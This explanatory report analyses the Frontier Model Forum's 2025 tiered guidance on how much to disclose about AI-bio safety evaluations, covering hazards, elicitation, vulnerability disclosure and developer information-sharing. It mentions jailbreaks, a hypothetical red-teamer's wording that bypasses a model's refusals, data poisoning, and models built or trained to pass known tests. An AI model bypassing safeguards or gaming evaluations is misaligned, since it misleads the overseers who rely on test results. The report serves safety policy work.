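# The Frontier Model Forum's Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations (2025)

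## What the brief is and why it limits disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a short document dated 18 March 2025, gives guidance on how much developers and researchers should reveal when they test AI models for dangerous biological ability. These tests, called AI-bio safety evaluations, assess whether a model's knowledge of biology or skill with biological problems could help someone cause large-scale harm. By March 2025, many developers of the most advanced models had published safety frameworks, company policies that commit them to running such tests, but it was less settled how much of the results they should publish. The document sorts the information into three tiers: some for the public, some for a limited circle of trusted recipients, and some for hardly anyone outside the developer.

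### The Forum and the standing of its guidance

The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In May 2024 it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining, and those six companies were its members when the brief came out. According to its *Membership* page, a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (roughly, general-purpose models at the state of the art) at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues, and does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and representatives of the members sit on its board. The Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $3 million for the 2025 fiscal year.

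The companies whose tests the guidance covers also fund and oversee the Frontier Model Forum, which wrote it. These companies run many of the tests and know what is in them, so their involvement is no reason to dismiss the guidance. But it is relevant to who benefits when the default is not to disclose.

The Frontier Model Forum drew on bi-monthly meetings of a working group, which included biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, to inform this brief and two others on biology. The brief names none of the participants. It has no legal force, and the Forum attached no monitoring, deadline or penalty to it. The Forum describes its recommendations as "general rather than absolute" and the brief as a whole as preliminary thinking across its member firms. It refers in the conclusion to an emerging expert consensus, but acknowledges in footnotes that experts may still disagree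 with how it classified each type of information, and that many of them wanted public disclosure of one item for which the brief does not recommend it. The Forum's *Publications* list contained no revised version as of September 2026.

### The tests in question

The brief covers benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, which the Frontier Model Forum had defined in a December 2024 taxonomy. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Software usually marks the answers, so anyone who has the questions can repeat the test and compare models. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, illustrated with photographs and micrographs, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund.

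In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model and change their approach as it responds, which tests the model's safeguards as well as its underlying knowledge. An uplift study measures human performance by comparing a group that attempts a task with the AI's help to a group that uses existing resources such as internet search. Researchers typically assign participants at random, and the task may take place on a computer or in a wet laboratory.

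Each evaluation method produces different sensitive information. A benchmark produces questions, answers and scores. A red-team exercise produces a record of attacks, including the ones that worked. An uplift study produces a set of tasks that specialists judged relevant to causing harm, along with evidence of where novices got stuck. A single rule to publish or withhold everything would suit this material poorly, which is one reason to sort by type of information.

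Reporting before the brief was uneven. An appendix to the Forum's taxonomy lists 18 public sources from 2023 and 2024 that documented or mentioned biological evaluations. The Forum warned that some of the blog posts and model cards (documents in which developers describe a model and its testing) might mention an evaluation without describing it in depth.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

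The Forum bases its case for withholding information on two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which it uses without fully defining. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home, facts that are harmless when only the owners know them.

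An attention hazard arises when somebody merely draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work, and anyone who points to promising ones shortens that search. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, is a harmless example of the effect of attention. It became a bestseller in the 1980s because Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban it attracted readers.

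Bostrom tells that story as a warning about clumsy suppression, but it raises a problem for any policy of secrecy, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. An obvious omission from a safety report could therefore attract some of the attention it was meant to avoid.

In Bostrom's scheme, an attention hazard is one type of information hazard, alongside data hazards (such as a specific blueprint) and idea hazards (a general notion that a capable person could develop alone). The Frontier Model Forum explains information hazards and attention hazards together in half a sentence, saying that reports may raise awareness of how people could misuse AI to create biological threats. This describes attention much better than it describes leaked detail. Redaction removes detail but does little about attention, since readers of a report that omits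 the name of every virus can still see that the developer thought virology worth testing.

### From two considerations to one rule

The Forum considers norms for sharing test information essential because models' biological capabilities are advancing so quickly. It says disclosure increases public trust that results are legitimate, credible and valid, and helps other researchers replicate studies, compare them and judge which methods work. But a report could also inform or attract an attacker. The Forum describes the task as "responsibly balancing" these considerations and adopts a "fundamentally precautionary" rule, under which information spreads more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not lead to information or attention hazards.

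The Forum's rule, read literally, differs from balancing benefits against risks. Let B be the good that publication would do, H the harm if an attacker used what was published, and p the probability that one does. Someone who balances will publish when B is greater than p × H. Under the rule, only p counts. The burden of proof therefore lies on disclosure, because someone who wants to publish must establish that p is very low, while someone who wants to withhold doesn't have to establish anything.

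This makes little difference in the worst cases. If H is a pandemic and B is a modest gain in scientific convenience, B exceeds p × H only when p is tiny, and balancing and precaution give the same answer. They give different answers when B is also large. Suppose that outside reviewers, given the full method, would have discovered that a test was too weak to detect a dangerous ability. Withholding the method then reduces safety, but a rule based only on p doesn't account for that loss.

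The best reason for accepting the rule anyway is that nobody can take back a publication. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observed that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological hazard. He also argued that citing hazards already in print is riskier than it looks, because each citation helps make dangerous details easy to find, and he left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. On this view, if ten teams hold similar results and each decides for itself whether to publish, the most optimistic team decides for all of them. A shared presumption against release guards against that in a way that weighing each case separately would not.

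The rule makes the evaluations harder for outside reviewers to check. A biologist who belongs to no trusted network sees only a summary, perhaps a risk level and a score. She can't tell whether the questions were hard enough or whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and she can't repeat the work. The Forum claims trust and replication as the benefits of disclosure, so the rule gives up most of those benefits wherever confidence is lacking. It also leaves the decision about what to disclose to parties with a stake in it. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and a company may have reasons to withhold information that have nothing to do with attackers, such as an unflattering result. An outsider can't tell from the report why something was left out.

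Attention hazards make this worse because they are very hard to measure. To know whether a report raised the risk, one would have to know what would-be attackers were already considering, whether they read the report, and what they would have done otherwise, and surveys can't reach them. The absence of an attack doesn't show that a report was harmless, since it may not have reached anyone capable of using it, or the harm may still be some years off. Checking whether the information is already public doesn't settle the matter either, because an attention hazard by definition can remain when it is. Bostrom suggests the amount of "buzz" around an idea as an index, but this is a crude measure. The brief's footnotes cite only one outside source, a post on biological AI by the research group Epoch AI, and offer no evidence on how often safety reports have informed or attracted anyone. The Forum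 does expect that further research on the hazards may change the guidelines.

A demand for high confidence about an unmeasurable quantity would, if applied literally, stop nearly all publication, including the brief itself. The Forum applies it more loosely. It describes its public tier as information that poses "minimal" hazards, which is a weaker standard than no hazards. It also recommends naming the model tested when that model is already publicly available. It concedes that this may increase information hazards, but reasons that outside security experts can then help to fix the problem, so it is again weighing the benefit, B, against the hazard. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum acknowledges that publications on AI and biological threats can themselves introduce both hazards, and promises to publish only after careful review by domain experts. In practice, "high confidence"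 seems to mean that a group of specialists read the text and did not object.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that existing security approaches in biology handle hazardous information poorly. They recommended anticipating the hazard before the work begins, considering how much the information would help good actors as well as bad ones, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. A system of tiers fits this test fairly well, since sending a detailed method to fifty vetted scientists helps defenders and gives attackers little. The test is arguably a better basis for the Forum's tiers than the precautionary sentence the Forum chose.

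### Two earlier proposals

The Forum had addressed the same problem eight months earlier, for safety tests in general. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) gives information hazards as one of several reasons to withhold material. Another is that the more a developer with bad intentions knows about a test's design, the more easily it can build a model that passes. A third is that published test questions may leak into the training data of later models, so that a high score reflects memory instead of ability. The Forum added that the law may protect some of the information.

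Unlike the biological risk, gaming and leakage threaten the validity of tests on any subject. They justify hiding test questions and, to some extent, the design, but not the results. They also stop justifying secrecy once evaluators retire a test, whereas a dangerous protocol stays dangerous. The 2024 brief was also more direct about the drawbacks of secrecy, stating that high opacity may make it harder for people to agree on which safety measures are necessary.

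Its proposed remedy was to publish some of the prompts or data and hide the rest. Outside experts can then use the sample to judge whether the questions are sound, and the hidden part still yields a score that memorisation has not inflated. This works well for most subjects but less well for biology, where the published sample must be harmless. The questions most relevant to the risk are the least safe to publish, so the public sample will tend to misrepresent the parts of the test that reviewers most want to examine.

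In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (April 2024), Kolt, Anderljung and eight colleagues at universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind started instead by asking who needs safety information in order to act on it. They proposed that developers report details of how they build and deploy models only to governments, and report risks, harms and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. In their biosecurity appendix, for example, a list of all biology-related training data goes only to government, while evaluation methods and results go to all three groups. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own.

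The Frontier Model Forum does not cite the paper by Kolt and colleagues, but both schemes match the audience to the sensitivity of the material. They differ in where they place the burden of proof. Kolt and colleagues treat reporting as the goal and information hazards as one obstacle among several, since malicious actors might intercept a report or its intended recipients might misuse it. Other obstacles include developers' fears for their intellectual property, reputations and legal position. They suggest remedies for each, including anonymised reports and legal safe harbours, and raise the possibility of an upfront payment that developers would recover in instalments by reporting in good faith. The Forum's brief has no equivalent of these incentives. It gives much more detail on what an evaluator may safely publish, and lets the evaluator decide whether to share anything at all.

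## Sorting an evaluation's contents into the three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information in a table. It recommends publishing 11 of them, sharing four within trusted networks and keeping three private. An asterisk marks the eight kinds whose tier may change depending on the results.

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (public) | The research question; the field of biology; the evaluation method in outline; full methods for public benchmarks; who took part; which models were tested\*; example tasks\*; how the evaluators analysed the data\*; a summary of the main findings\*; full results on public benchmarks; the study's limitations |
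| Tier 2 (trusted networks) | Complete threat models\*; evaluation methods in depth; detailed interpretation of the results\*; "high-level" model enhancements\* |
| Tier 3 (private) | Vulnerabilities of a specific model\*; training data; private datasets |

### What goes in the public report

Tier 1 contains what the Forum thinks evaluators can safely put in a research paper. Evaluators should state their research question and the general domain, such as biology, so that readers know the scope of the test. They may also name a sub-domain, such as virology. The Forum adds in footnotes that the question should not reveal hazardous information about the threat model (who might cause harm, how, and with what help from the AI), and that some results may justify leaving out the sub-domain.

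The next item is an outline of the method: whether the evaluators ran a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial, and what kind of ability they tested, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols. For a benchmark, the Forum wants one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus redacted. Readers can learn a lot from one question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. Readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's general description whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a broad summary would count as a good answer. An example question would have clarified much of this.

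The guidance asks for example questions in two places, on slightly different terms. Under evaluation methods, the Forum asks for one redacted question without further conditions. Under task examples, it asks evaluators to share examples only if they don't add to the hazard, to make clear that they are low-risk, and to move hazardous ones to Tier 2 or 3. The two entries are compatible whenever evaluators can find a harmless question or make one harmless by redacting it, which is probably possible for most benchmarks.

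When a benchmark is already public, the Forum asks for full methods and results. Anyone can obtain the questions, so describing how the evaluators used them reveals little.

For studies that involve people, evaluators should describe the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system, because both affect how far the results can be trusted. They should also report how well the participants did, so that readers can compare the model with people. A model that scores 40% is well below specialists if they average 80%, but above them if they average 25%. The Forum judges that publishing this human baseline probably wouldn't add to the risk.

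Naming the model lets other researchers put the result in context and repeat or extend the test. Evaluators should also explain how they calculated their figures in enough detail for critics to assess them. Any part of that explanation that specifies a capability useful for misuse moves to Tier 2. The findings appear as summaries, even when the data behind them are private. The Forum's examples are a model's accuracy on benchmarks and an overall risk level, such as medium, high or critical, both before and after the developer applies safeguards.

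Finally, evaluators should acknowledge limitations, including doubts about statistical power, bias and whether the results generalise, to help readers avoid misinterpreting the findings and to improve later tests. The Forum also wants them to say whether a benchmark consists of a single question or a series. It doesn't explicitly ask for the number of questions, although readers need that number to work out the margin of error.

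### What stays out of the public report

Evaluators should share fully specified threat models only with trusted contacts (Tier 2), who need them for detailed technical discussion. The Forum would keep models of very high-magnitude threats mostly private, even from those contacts. In-depth methods, especially innovative or experimental ones, also belong in Tier 2, as do datasets too hazardous or proprietary to publish.

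The same tier covers detailed interpretation of the results, both what success on a proxy task implies about a real harmful outcome and what the scores mean for risk. The Forum wants experts to be able to comment on this reasoning, but it worries that details of hazardous results would inform or attract attackers. The last Tier 2 item is model enhancements, which evaluators usually call elicitation. These are methods of bringing out more of a model's ability, such as fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools or organises its work into steps). Other researchers need the details to interpret and reproduce a score, but an attacker could use them to get more out of a model.

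The Forum thinks the risks of sharing Tier 3 information outweigh the benefits, even within a trusted network. This tier covers specific vulnerabilities, which might be methods of getting hazardous output from a particular model. It also covers training data that made a model better at a biology benchmark, and other private datasets that evaluators use in testing, such as unpublished question sets. Developers may still announce that they left certain data out of training, as OpenAI did when it said that it had filtered some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the training data of its gpt-oss models.

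Several subjects are split between Tier 1 and Tier 2 by level of detail. The overall risk level and the research question go in Tier 1, which is public, while the full threat model and much of the reasoning behind the risk level go in Tier 2. The Forum gives examples of what counts as "high-level" but no test for it, although much of the sorting depends on that term.

### An invented example with an unremarkable result

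In this invented example, a developer has a private benchmark of 200 short-answer questions. Each question describes a routine laboratory procedure that went wrong and asks for the cause. The model answers 76 correctly (38%). Twenty biologists with doctorates, working without AI, average 52%.

This result is unremarkable because the model falls well short of the experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), expert performance can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, assuming that risk becomes unacceptable only when capabilities approach that level. The gap is also too large for the choice of questions to easily explain. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly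 31% to 45%. The experts' average is also uncertain because there are only twenty of them.

Under the guidance, the developer would publish most of what the previous two paragraphs contain. It would name the model and say that it tested whether the model could diagnose failed laboratory procedures as well as trained biologists. It would describe the test's format and grading, and include one example question, perhaps about a DNA-copying reaction that yielded no product. It would give both scores, the biologists' qualifications, and its overall judgement of the risk. Among the limitations, it would state that written questions don't test manual skill and that the score has a margin of error of about seven points.

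The developer would share with a trusted network how it chose and checked the questions, its full grading rubric, and the scores by topic. It would explain the threat model, including why troubleshooting might be an obstacle for a novice attacker, and why it thinks a model that scores 38% doesn't remove that obstacle. If the model scored nearly as well as the biologists on one topic, the developer would discuss that with the network. The network would also receive the prompts, the tools and the details of any fine-tuning.

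The developer would withhold the other 199 questions and their answers, the data it used to improve the model at such tasks, and any specific method its testers found for bypassing the model's refusals.

Even in this easy case, it's debatable which tier the questions belong in. The Forum mentions proprietary benchmarks among the things evaluators may share in Tier 2. Under Tier 3, it restricts private datasets to model developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision, but it says in a footnote that sharing them with trusted networks may sometimes be valuable. If an academic biosecurity group asked for the 200 questions, the developer could cite the guidance to justify either agreeing or refusing.

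A real test from August 2025 is quite similar. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a set of 52 unpublished laboratory protocols with three questions on each. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves, then introduced realistic errors, such as improper homogenisation technique. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Every model it tested scored lower. Outsiders learned the test's size, format, authorship and human baseline without seeing the questions. They could also see that OpenAI had chosen a fairly demanding threshold, since the median expert score would have been lower.

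### The disagreement over elicitation

A reader of the invented report can't tell how hard the developer tried to get a good score. Perhaps the developer ran the model once per question without tools, when web search and repeated attempts would have raised the score to 55%. The published 38% would then be accurate, but the conclusion that the model falls short of experts would be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum recognises this problem in its report on capability assessments, noting that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. So elicitation details are probably the most useful part of Tier 2 for judging whether a low score is reassuring.

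The Forum is inconsistent about where model enhancements go. Its table places "high-level" model enhancements in Tier 2, but the text labels the same entry "details of" model enhancements, and footnote 8 says that evaluators may be able to publish higher-level information, such as the number of hours spent or general principles like tool use. The text and the footnote are consistent if the outline is public and the details are restricted. The table's label looks like a drafting error, but a developer who reads only the table would withhold the outline as well.

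According to the same footnote, many experts wanted developers to disclose enhancements publicly. The Forum left this item out of Tier 1 for lack of consensus, but it doesn't say how many experts objected or why. Under a precautionary rule, disagreement among experts favours withholding, so objections from a minority may have been enough to keep the item out.

Experts elsewhere also disagree about sharing elicitation methods. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, that asks developers to publish these methods and have an independent party vouch for any sensitive details they omit. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

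Both positions are reasonable, partly because "enhancements" covers very different things. If a developer reveals that the model had web search and five attempts at each question, attackers learn nothing they wouldn't have tried anyway. But releasing a dataset for fine-tuning a model on tasks relevant to biological weapons could help them a good deal. Sorting enhancements by technique would remove much of the disagreement.

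OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI simulated a capable adversary before release. It trained a version of the model to comply with unsafe requests and browse the web, and trained it further on expert data relevant to biological risk. OpenAI published that outline and gave non-public details of the datasets, methods and scaffolding to the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including by adding training data on debugging protocols and a new troubleshooting test with uncontaminated questions. Some recommendations only concerned the clarity of the write-up, but the advice about training data would have been hard to give from the public outline alone. This is good evidence for sharing the details with outside experts, though it doesn't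 show that the wider public needs them.

### Uplift studies

The guidance on uplift studies appears to contradict itself. The Forum writes in the Tier 2 entry on in-depth methods that evaluations such as uplift studies "should remain among trusted networks, or kept private". Yet under Tier 1, it asks evaluators to state publicly when they ran a controlled trial, describe the participants, and report how they performed.

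The restriction probably applies only to the detailed methodology, since it appears in the entry on that subject. A developer could then publish how many students without laboratory training attempted the tasks, state that half of the students used AI, and give each group's success rate. It would withhold the tasks, the instructions and the record of where people got stuck. This would keep the hazardous part of the study confidential and still tell the public whether the AI helped.

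But the sentence as written is about the studies themselves, and a developer that preferred to publish nothing could rely on it. That would be a serious loss, because the Forum says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that expert-led red-teaming and uplift studies can provide more externally valid evidence of risk than automated tests can. On the strict reading, the public would see the automated tests in detail but might never learn that the stronger evidence from red-teaming and uplift studies existed.

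### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

The Forum also withholds some material for commercial reasons. In Tier 2, it groups datasets that are too sensitive to publish with proprietary ones. In Tier 3, it cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as reasons for keeping training data private. The table shows only each item's tier, not which reasons apply to it.

Other publications also mix security and commercial reasons for withholding information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises protecting "sensitive intellectual property such as training data and model weights" when outside assessors examine a model. McCaslin and colleagues list national security risks and proprietary methods together among the things their standard should not force developers to publish. The two reasons do sometimes overlap, since stolen model weights would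 be both a commercial loss and a security risk.

Hazard and commercial secrecy still need to be treated as separate reasons for restricting material, because the suitable recipients differ. A rival developer with a careful biosecurity team may be a good recipient for a hazardous set of questions. The same rival is about the worst recipient for a set that is a trade secret, though an academic reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement would be fine. The Forum includes other AI developers in its trusted networks, which makes sense for hazardous material but much less sense for proprietary material.

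Developers may also hide test questions to keep them out of later models' training data. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a single example and keep many of the benefits of a private benchmark. One question out of 200 also has little commercial value to a competitor, and redaction can deal with most hazards. None of these three reasons is therefore a strong excuse for leaving out the one example that the Forum requests.

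In the hypothetical case, the questions cover routine laboratory work, so the biological hazard is small. The developer may be withholding them because it paid specialists to write them or because it wants to reuse the test. Both are legitimate reasons, but if the developer cites an information hazard instead, readers will think the test is more dangerous than it is, and would-be attackers may take an interest in it. If the developer briefly stated the real reason beside each omission, outside reviewers would know whether a confidentiality agreement could get them access.

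## When the results change the tier, and who receives what is withheld

The default tiers suit results like the one in the invented example, where the model fell well short of the experts. For other results, the Frontier Model Forum allows eight kinds of information to change tier. Four are public by default: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. Threat models, detailed interpretation and model enhancements start in the trusted network, and specific vulnerabilities start as private.

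The results can only tighten restrictions on the four public items and loosen them on vulnerabilities, but they can move the trusted-network items either way. For instance, evaluators may publish some of their interpretation in general terms, but the most serious threat models should stay largely private. The table's eight asterisks leave out two items whose disclosure also depends on the results. In footnotes, the Forum lets evaluators hide the sub-domain or describe the participants only in general terms.

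### Vulnerabilities, inability claims and crossed thresholds

The strictest rule covers exploitable vulnerabilities. Evaluators should give the details only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the model's developer, a company that deploys it, or a national security agency. They may tell the trusted network that a model can be exploited, without naming the model or describing the method. They may share the details more widely once the developer has patched the vulnerability, or after a preset period (the Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months).

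It's unclear what should happen if nobody fixes the flaw. The time limit allows wider sharing after 12 months, but elsewhere in the brief the Forum says that evaluators should not publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until someone has fixed it. Both rules can hold if "more widely" means only within the trusted network, but the Forum doesn't say so. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't patch copies that other people already have. If publication has to wait for a patch, a flaw in such a model might stay secret indefinitely, but if the time limit is enough, the flaw becomes public while people can still exploit it.

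The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency, across all categories, when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability claim"). They reason that a model without the capability offers attackers little, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list inability as one of three arguments that developers typically use to show that a model poses acceptable risk. The other two are that safeguards would prevent harm and that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions.

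The argument that there is little to exploit is partly circular because it assumes the inability claim is true, which is what outside reviewers would be trying to establish. It also doesn't apply to all evaluation materials and methods. A set of questions about growing dangerous viruses is just as sensitive when the model fails as when it passes, and attackers could use published elicitation methods on a stronger model a year later. The argument about checking is better, since an inability claim is only as reliable as the testers' effort to bring out the capability. The Forum describes this view without adopting it.

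If a model crosses a capability threshold (a level of ability that the developer treats as calling for stronger safeguards), researchers "may choose" under the guidance to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall risk level. The guidance permits this but does not require it, and the permission covers only potentially harmful information, so it gives no reason to withhold the rest of the report.

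### The invented benchmark with two other results

The invented benchmark has 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures, on which twenty biologists averaged 52%. Suppose the developer sets its threshold at the biologists' average and a new model answers 142 questions correctly (71%). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 77%, so the model has clearly crossed the threshold.

The shortest report the guidance permits might give only the model's risk level before safeguards (high) and after them (medium). But the developer would have little reason to publish so little. The research question, the outline of the method, the biologists' qualifications and the study's limitations have no asterisk. The 71% score isn't very sensitive either, because an attacker who already knows that the risk is high would learn almost nothing more from it. Reviewers need the score to judge whether "high"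 is the right description. An attacker would learn more from a breakdown by topic, which shows where the model is most helpful, and the developer could keep that within the trusted network.

Now suppose the model scores 38%, as in the original example, but only because it refused 90 of the questions. A red-teamer finds that a certain way of wording requests stops the refusals. The model then answers 136 questions correctly (68%), and the same wording works on hazardous requests. Under the guidance, the developer would report the finding to the companies that host the model and perhaps to a national security agency. It could tell the trusted network that someone had bypassed a model's refusals, without identifying the model or the wording. It would publish the finding after fixing the flaw.

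Until then, either score would cause a problem in the developer's public report. A score of 38% would lead readers to think, wrongly, that the model knows less than the biologists, and a score of 68% might reveal that something gets past the refusals. The best solution is probably to repeat the test on a version of the model without refusal training and publish that score. Readers would then learn what the model can do without learning that anyone had found a bypass.

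### What a missing item reveals

If developers follow these rules, the public will learn most about harmless models and least about dangerous ones. This makes sense because the details of a grave finding are the most useful to attackers, and the developer and the government are best placed to act on it. But after a grave finding, the public also has the most at stake in whether the safeguards work, and the developer has the strongest commercial reason to say little.

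Selectively withholding items also reveals information. Suppose one evaluation in ten crosses a threshold, and developers withhold the score in 90% of those cases and, for commercial reasons, in 10% of the others. Of 100 evaluations, nine that crossed the threshold and nine that didn't would have no published score. A reader who noticed a missing score should therefore raise the probability of a crossed threshold from 10% to 50%, which creates the attention hazard that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

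Developers could avoid this by deciding what to publish before they know the results and keeping to that decision. But a rule strict enough for the worst result would remove harmless detail from every report. Developers could also let someone else decide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes an uplift study of laboratory novices, which the Forum is funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews all the results, and its review determines whether and when they are published. Because the board reviews the results whatever they are, a short delay reveals little.

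A model's name is especially hard to hide. If a study names four popular models and calls a fifth "Model E", many readers will guess which one it is. The Forum's guidance on names is also inconsistent. The Forum wants evaluators to name a model that is already public, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help. But in its discussion of results-dependent information, the Forum says evaluators should not publish which model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, and it makes no exception for public models.

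Evaluators could mostly meet both aims by telling the developer privately first, then naming the model, but not the method, after a fix. This doesn't work for a model with downloadable weights, since no fix will reach every copy. Naming such a model would prompt the companies that host it to add filters, but it would also tell attackers which model to download. If evaluators can reach the main hosts privately, they have little to gain from naming the model straight away.

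### Who belongs in each tier

Tiers 2 and 3, the restricted tiers, both include government agencies. Tier 2 also includes rival developers.

| Recipient | Tier 2 (trusted networks) | Tier 3 (private) |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model's developer | Yes | Yes |
| Government agencies | Relevant agencies | Those that need the information for a decision, such as national security bodies |
| The evaluator | Yes | Yes, where it needs the information |
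| Other AI developers | Yes | Generally no, though possibly private test datasets |
| Trusted researchers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Yes | No |

The restricted tiers differ mainly in why someone receives the information. Tier 2 recipients can use it to improve research and testing, while Tier 3 recipients have to act on a specific risk. A public health agency might therefore see a threat model but not a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say who decides which researchers to trust, or how a researcher could apply for access.

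### What developers share with each other

Ten days after the date on the brief, the Forum announced a voluntary agreement through which its members can share sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025) lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards) and data poisoning.
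- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safer model development, incident response, evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and assessing a company's own vulnerabilities. A company may, for example, create synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, but it may not use a rival's disclosure simply to make its product more capable. Without such limits, companies would have a good commercial reason not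 to share information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes) in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, had written in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear, and the two updates only partly answer that criticism. Neither gives the number of exchanges, describes a particular flaw that a member fixed, or specifies whether anyone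 shared the results of a biological evaluation.

The exchanges also go further than the brief seems to allow. A collection of working jailbreaks contains specific methods of exploiting models, which belong in Tier 3, and rival developers normally receive only Tier 2 information. The members may have patched the jailbreaks before sharing them. They may also have reasoned that rivals need to know about a jailbreak because it often works on other models. That would be a sensible reason, but it would mean the brief draws the boundary of Tier 3 too narrowly.

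Governments are not yet part of the arrangement. In February 2026, the Forum planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, and in May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that many developers already had their own voluntary channels with the US government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. A disclosure law could make a Tier 2 document public, so companies have reason to be cautious about volunteering information.

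### Who can use the Virology Capabilities Test

The Frontier Model Forum says the Virology Capabilities Test, a restricted dataset, is available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety, which is roughly the membership of Tier 2. The Forum has been more cautious about a benchmark of around 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that Nemesys Insights developed. When it announced the benchmark, it was withholding the dataset, the software and the related research papers pending a review of their information hazards.

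Outsiders can still see scores when access to a test is restricted. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a developer's results on 107 text-only questions from a July 2026 release of the 279-question virology test. Readers can compare models without seeing the questions, but they need to check which version and subset each developer used. The European Commission will also have the test, since SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would integrate it into the assessment framework of the Commission's AI Office.

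Every additional recipient makes it more likely that questions will leak into a model's training data. SecureBio therefore keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have memorised the answers. SecureBio also adds distinctive strings of text to its evaluations and checks whether any tasks have leaked. When it runs its private tests for a developer, it withholds the answers, and it reports only summary statistics so that the developer can't train its model to pass particular tasks. The developer may therefore know less about the test than the evaluator does, a possibility that the Forum's tiers largely don't account for.

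### What governments can require

California now requires some of the disclosure that the Forum leaves to developers. Its law SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that releases such a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

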